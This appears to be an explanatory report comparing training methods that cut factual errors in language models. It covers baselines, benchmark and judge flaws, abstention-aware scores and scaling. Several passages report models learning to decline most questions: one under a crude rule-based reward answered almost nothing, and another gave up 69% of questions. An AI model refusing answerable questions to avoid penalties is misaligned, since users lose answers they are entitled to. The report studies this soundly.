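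The evidence from training models to abstain suggests that training improves how they express uncertainty more than how well they detect it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that checking whether the original model's samples agreed in meaning identified doubtful questions about as well as TruthRL did. TruthRL lets the model express that uncertainty in a single response, which is more convenient and takes less compute, but most of the information was there before training. When told to answer every question, Binary RAR's model was about as accurate as before training.

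Training a model to express doubt better also seems to have a limit, because it can't supply information that the model doesn't have. Adding a probe that reads a second model's internal activity improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the ranking score rose from 79% to 87%, even though the first probe had been trained on the same question set.

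A model's internal activity may reveal little more about its mistakes than the activity of another model that reads its answers. In another test, Tan and colleagues had other models read answers written by Qwen2.5-7B and trained probes on those models' internal activity. On self-consistent errors, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself had a ranking score of 82.5%. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B, a model from another developer and less than half the size, scored 81.3%, and one on Llama-3.1-70B scored 87.4%.

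## How do the reported gains compare across question-answering benchmarks?

The main studies report reducing errors by 10% to 80%. The table below lists one or two results from each as error rates, so lower is better. The figures are claim error rates for long answers and wrong-answer rates for short ones, with two exceptions. Self-RAG's PopQA figure also counts abstentions as errors, and F-DPO's figure is the share of whole answers that a judge model scored below 5 out of 10.

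| Method and model | Training data | Search when answering | Test and checker | Baseline | Error rate | Cut in points | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG, Llama 2 7B | 146,000 marked-up answers | Yes | PopQA, reference string | Same answers, no tokens or passages | 51.3% → 45.1% | 6.2 | 12% |
| Self-RAG, Llama 2 7B | As above | Yes | Biographies, FActScore | As above | 21.8% → 18.8% | 3.0 | 14% |
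| FactTune-FS, Llama 2 7B | Pairs of biographies | No | Biographies, FActScore | Llama-2-Chat | 25.2% → 10.5% | 14.7 | 58% |
| FLAME, Llama 2 70B | General instructions | No | Biographies, FActScore | Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO | 57.7% → 52.1% | 5.6 | 10% |
| Mask-DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions on many topics | No | Biographies, FActScore | Before training | 69.7% → 60.6% | 9.1 | 13% |
| F-DPO, Qwen3-8B | General preference pairs | No | Held-out prompts, GPT-4o-mini | Before training | 42.4% → 8.4% | 34.0 | 80% |
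| GRPO with relevance reward, Llama-3.1-8B | Synthetic factual prompts | No | Biographies, VeriScore | Before training | 74.1% → 52.9% | 21.2 | 29% |
| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B | Real chatbot prompts | No | Biographies, GPT-4.1 models | Before training | 76.2% → 45.8% | 30.4 | 40% |
| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B | As above | No | PopQA, GPT-4.1 | Before training | 71.2% → 26.8% | 44.4 | 62% |
| TruthRL, Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG questions | Yes | CRAG, Llama-3.3-70B | Before training | 43.5% → 19.4% | 24.1 | 55% |
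| TruthRL, Llama-3.1-8B | As above | Yes | MuSiQue, Llama-3.3-70B | Before training | 73.0% → 15.9% | 57.1 | 78% |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods. F-DPO and TruthRL each have a row with almost the same relative reduction (80% and 78%), but F-DPO's figure is for long answers that a small OpenAI model rated poorly, while TruthRL's is for short questions that the trained model mostly stopped answering.

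Self-RAG's error cuts look small partly because Asai and colleagues also gave the baseline retrieved passages. The Self-RAG rows therefore measure what its training adds to retrieval, while most of the other rows measure what training adds to a model without retrieval. In the Self-RAG tests, passages alone lowered the untuned Llama 2 7B's claim error rate on biographies from 55.5% to 22.0%, a bigger relative cut than FactTune's, although plain retrieval did far worse in the Corrective RAG tests.

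### How the baseline changes the gain

In the 2023 preprint by Tian and colleagues, 10.5% of the tuned Llama 2's biography claims were wrong. The size of that gain depends on the model they compare it with:

| Baseline | Its claim error rate | Cut in points | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the same answers, no DPO | 29.9% | 19.4 | 65% |
| The same model with DoLa | 30.4% | 19.9 | 65% |
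| Llama-2-Chat | 25.2% | 14.7 | 58% |
| The fine-tuned model with inference-time intervention | 24.0% | 13.5 | 56% |

The same result, reported as precision, is a 28% rise over the fine-tuned model or a 20% rise over Llama-2-Chat. Counting wrong claims per biography reverses the order of these two baselines, because Llama-2-Chat had the lower error rate but wrote longer biographies. The tuned model made 2.0 wrong claims per biography, compared with 5.2 for the fine-tuned model and 6.4 for Llama-2-Chat, cuts of 61% and 69% respectively. When Tian and colleagues tuned Llama-2-Chat itself, the error rate fell only from 25.2% to 16.9%, a cut of 33% (21% in the later version of the paper).

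The choice of baseline matters just as much in the reinforcement learning studies. Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that TruthRL reduces hallucinations by 40.1% on average. This matches the drop in Llama's average wrong-answer rate with retrieval, from 58.9% to 18.8%, so the figure is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 68%. But the 58.9% comes from a copy of Llama that ordinary supervised fine-tuning had made worse. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, which had a rate of 54.1%, the reduction is 35.3 points, or 65%.

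Chaduvula and colleagues report that F-DPO cuts Llama-3-8B's hallucination rate by 47%, from 29.0% to 15.4%. The 29.0% is the rate after ordinary DPO, which had raised it from the original model's 25.8%. Measured from the original model, the cut is 40%.

Relative figures also favor models that already make few errors. F-DPO cut Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate from 7.2% to 0.8%, an 89% reduction. The 80% reduction for Qwen3-8B removed more than five times as many bad answers. Relative figures can also make a modest gain in accuracy look large. Chaduvula and colleagues' abstract reports a 17% improvement on TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

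### Biographies and PopQA are not the same test in every study

Llama 2 has written biographies for several of these studies. Its precision without retrieval or any factuality training varies enormously:

| Study | Version of Llama 2 | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 7B, pretrained | 39.1% |
| Self-RAG | 7B, pretrained | 44.5% |
| Self-RAG | 13B, chat | 55.9% |
| FactTune preprint | 7B, chat | 74.8% |
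| *Beyond Under-Alignment* | 7B, chat | 82.1% |

The 13B chat model scores about 20 points below a smaller model in the same family, which makes sense only if the tests differ. They differ partly in the people they cover. Tian and colleagues asked for short biographies of well-known people, who appear far more often in training data than obscure people do. A ten-point gain on their test may therefore not be comparable to a ten-point gain on a test about obscure people.

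The checkers differ too, since FActScore relies on Wikipedia and VeriScore on Google results. Chen, Asai and colleagues used their own prompt to have GPT-4.1 extract the claims, then had a smaller version of the model compare each claim with ten short passages about the person. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found 10.3 supported claims per biography and a precision of 25.9% with VeriScore, while the Mask-DPO study found 16.8 supported claims and a precision of 30.3% with FActScore. The precision scores are fairly close, but adding five supported claims would raise the count by about 49% in the first study and 30% in the second.

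PopQA varies at least as much. Asai and colleagues used only the 1,399 obscure questions and accepted any response that contained the reference answer. Suppose the question is who designed the fictional Lenz footbridge, and the model answers that Elin Varga designed it with help from Pál Somogyi. That response passes because it contains the right name, but a judge model would probably mark it wrong.

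Chen, Asai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge answers, gave the model no passages and told it to say "I don't know" when unsure. Their trained model had a lower error rate on PopQA than Self-RAG (26.8% against 45.1%), but it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions and got only 18.0% right, while Self-RAG got 54.9% right. PretrainRL's 37.7% on PopQA comes from yet another setup, in which the model had trained on PopQA questions.

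Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. Three studies each trained the same model with both DPO and online reinforcement learning, and online training matched or beat DPO in all three. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found almost no difference in precision, while Chen, Asai and colleagues found that DPO removed less than half as many errors as online training. Wei, Yang and colleagues found the widest gap, 32 points. DPO lowered Llama's average wrong-answer rate from 54.1% to only 51.1%, while TruthRL, the online method, lowered it to 18.8%. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered the rate to 31.7% after three rounds, but it rose to 42.8% after a fourth.

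### What each question set tests

| Question set | Questions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia | Recalling or finding one fact |
| TriviaQA | Questions by trivia enthusiasts | Recalling fairly well-known facts |
| PopQA | Short questions generated from a database of facts | Many subjects are obscure |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles | Combining facts |
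| MuSiQue | Chains of two to four linked questions | Getting every link right |
| CRAG | Varied factual questions for testing RAG, including comparisons | Using imperfect search results |
| ASQA | Ambiguous questions that need a long answer | Covering each meaning, with citations |

Retrieval helps most with obscure facts, which are the focus of PopQA. In Asai and colleagues' tests, adding retrieved passages raised Alpaca 7B's accuracy by 23 points on PopQA and 10 on TriviaQA. ChatGPT gained 21.5 points on PopQA but lost 8.6 on TriviaQA, where it already answered most questions correctly without the passages, and they seem to have led it away from some correct answers.

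Self-RAG's citations improved on ASQA, but its exact match score did not. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, training on preference pairs made from biographies lowered accuracy on short questions.

Rewards produce different gains on different sets. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG questions with two rewards, one that values only correct answers and one that penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions. These are the shares of questions it answered correctly and wrongly with retrieved passages:

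| Test | Before: correct / wrong | Only correct answers rewarded | Abstaining better than a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 48.8% / 43.5% | 60.3% / 39.5% | 56.6% / 19.4% |
| NQ | 44.9% / 50.7% | 59.5% / 40.5% | 53.7% / 24.9% |
| HotpotQA | 44.6% / 49.0% | 62.9% / 37.0% | 52.3% / 14.9% |
| MuSiQue | 12.5% / 73.0% | 26.1% / 73.7% | 15.0% / 15.9% |

On MuSiQue, rewarding only correct answers doubled accuracy and left the wrong-answer rate roughly unchanged, because the model stopped abstaining. The other reward cut the wrong-answer rate by 57 points but raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, and the model declined to answer 69% of the questions. Which reward looks better therefore depends on whether a paper reports only accuracy or only hallucinations.

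Errors fell most on the hardest test, where there were the most wrong answers to replace with "I don't know". On CRAG's comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, most of the removed errors instead became correct answers. TruthRL lowered wrong answers on these questions from 39.8% to 16.5% and raised correct ones from 49.5% to 68.9%.

### Errors in the questions

When Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced SimpleQA in 2024, they noted that NQ and TriviaQA no longer distinguish leading models. But in *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to 1,000, dropping many because they were repetitive (119 were about when towns in Colombia were founded) or because their source websites restrict use by AI developers.

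Some questions had faulty reference answers. When Haas, Yona and colleagues compared 1,218 of the remaining questions with their sources, they removed 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The share in the full set is probably lower, because they had already favored questions that three leading models all got wrong. If a reference answer is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked as an error, so the question appears hard.

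The original grading instructions were also too strict about numbers. The reference answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578, and the grader marked a model wrong for answering 2,111,532. When a number doesn't need to be exact, the new version accepts a range around it. Removing the disputed questions and accepting these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, a larger difference than many of those between training methods.

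Cleaning a benchmark can introduce a new bias. Haas, Yona and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick out the hard questions. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and two newer Claude models scored about 4 points lower, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. A set built from one model's mistakes will tend to be harder for that model, and perhaps for related models.

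### Errors by the judges

Different judge models often grade short answers the same way. Wei, Yang and colleagues graded the CRAG answers with three judges, and TruthRL's wrong-answer rate was 18.2%, 19.4% and 20.2%. Training cut the rate by about 25 percentage points under each judge.

Using a crude judge to supply the training reward can make a model much less useful. When a simple rule-based check replaced the judge model during training, Llama got only 3.6% of CRAG questions wrong but almost none right, because it declined nearly everything. The rules probably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, so the model kept losing points for answering and learned to decline.

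Long answers are harder to judge. In Tian and colleagues' human evaluation, FActScore's ratings of the untuned model were 9 points too high for biographies and 13 points too low for medical answers. After tuning, its ratings of the medical answers were only 3 points too low, so it showed a gain of 27 points on medical questions where the human checkers found 18. A constant bias would not have affected the measured gain, but FActScore's bias changed as the model's writing changed.

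Ratings from general quality judges may barely reflect factual errors. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in a response, a judge model's rating rose by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Training Qwen3-8B on this judge's ratings raised its average claim error rate on long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues skipped human checks because of an estimated cost of $4 per response, so nobody knows how far the gain measured by the checker differs from what a person would find.

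### Newer tests that count abstentions separately

SimpleQA Verified reports how often a model answers as well as how often it is right. These results are from September 2025, so the models are now old, but they show how much the choice of score matters:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F1 | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | 11.7 |
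| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% | 39.9 | −19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.4 | −50.5 |

GPT-4.1 scores well above Claude Opus 4 on F1, the benchmark's official score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on the questions the model attempted. When wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones, Claude Opus 4 leads by a wide margin because it made about a quarter as many errors. All these models worked from memory. With search, scores on this test are nearly perfect, so it is of little use for evaluating Self-RAG or other methods that retrieve.

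AA-Omniscience's main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, on a scale from −100 to 100. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and its instructions state that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. When Jackson and colleagues released it in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with 36% of questions answered correctly and about 31% incorrectly.

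Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports. Its accuracy was about 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's 39%, which implies that it got about 40% wrong. It therefore gave more wrong answers than the previous leader but scored higher because it also gave more correct ones.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but the best accuracy on the harder set is still 79%. A model with that accuracy gets at most 21% of the questions wrong, even if it never abstains. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the secret ones, so there is no sign that developers have inflated their results by training on the published questions.

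The FACTS suite includes a similar test of memory, FACTS Parametric. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), its questions reflect what many users want to know, and Wikipedia supports every answer. Wikipedia's coverage makes it more likely that a model's training data included the fact, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a failure of recall. The questions ask about facts that don't change, or they specify a date. Like SimpleQA Verified, FACTS Parametric keeps questions that models found hard.

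These scores don't show which training methods produced them. A model can improve on AA-Omniscience because it is larger, was trained on more text or has learned to abstain. Researchers at Meta wrote or co-wrote three of the studies in the main table (FLAME, TruthRL and the one on relevance rewards), but all three describe experiments on open models that were already public. They don't document how Meta or any other leading developer trains its products.

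### Do the gains hold for larger models?

Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tian and colleagues tested no model larger than 7B, and the main results for Binary RAR and the relevance reward come from models no larger than 8B. In re-runs, Self-RAG helped a 70B model more than an 8B model, except on biographies. FLAME also used a 70B model, and its gains were small.

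TruthRL has the widest range of sizes. These are its wrong-answer rates on CRAG:

| Model | Before | After | Cut in points | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.4% | 16.2% | 29.2 | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.1% | 21.5% | 23.6 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4% | 17.3% | 21.1 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 19.4% | 24.1 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.1% | 18.2% | 8.9 | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.4% | 17.3% | 9.1 | 34% |

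The method still works at 70B, but the gain is much smaller, both in percentage points and in relative terms. The larger models made fewer errors to begin with, and all six models ended up with error rates between 16% and 22%. At 70B, accuracy fell slightly, from 58.5% to 57.9%, so the removed errors became abstentions, not correct answers. The 8B model gained nearly 8 points of accuracy on the same test.

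Wei, Yang and colleagues also compared the trained 70B model with GPT-5, which got more CRAG questions right (67.0%) but also more wrong (24.7%). Across all four question sets, the trained model got an average of 21.0% wrong and GPT-5 got 28.3% wrong, but GPT-5 scored higher when the score also counted correct answers. Both models are well behind the best current models.

F-DPO's gains follow model size less closely. The hallucination rate fell by 89% for the 14B model and by 31% for the 1B model, which fits Chaduvula and colleagues' statement that larger models gained more. But it fell by 80% for Qwen3-8B and by only 6% for the slightly larger Gemma-2-9B, and it rose from 9.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-2-2B. Across these seven models from three families, the family and the starting error rate seem to matter at least as much as the number of parameters.
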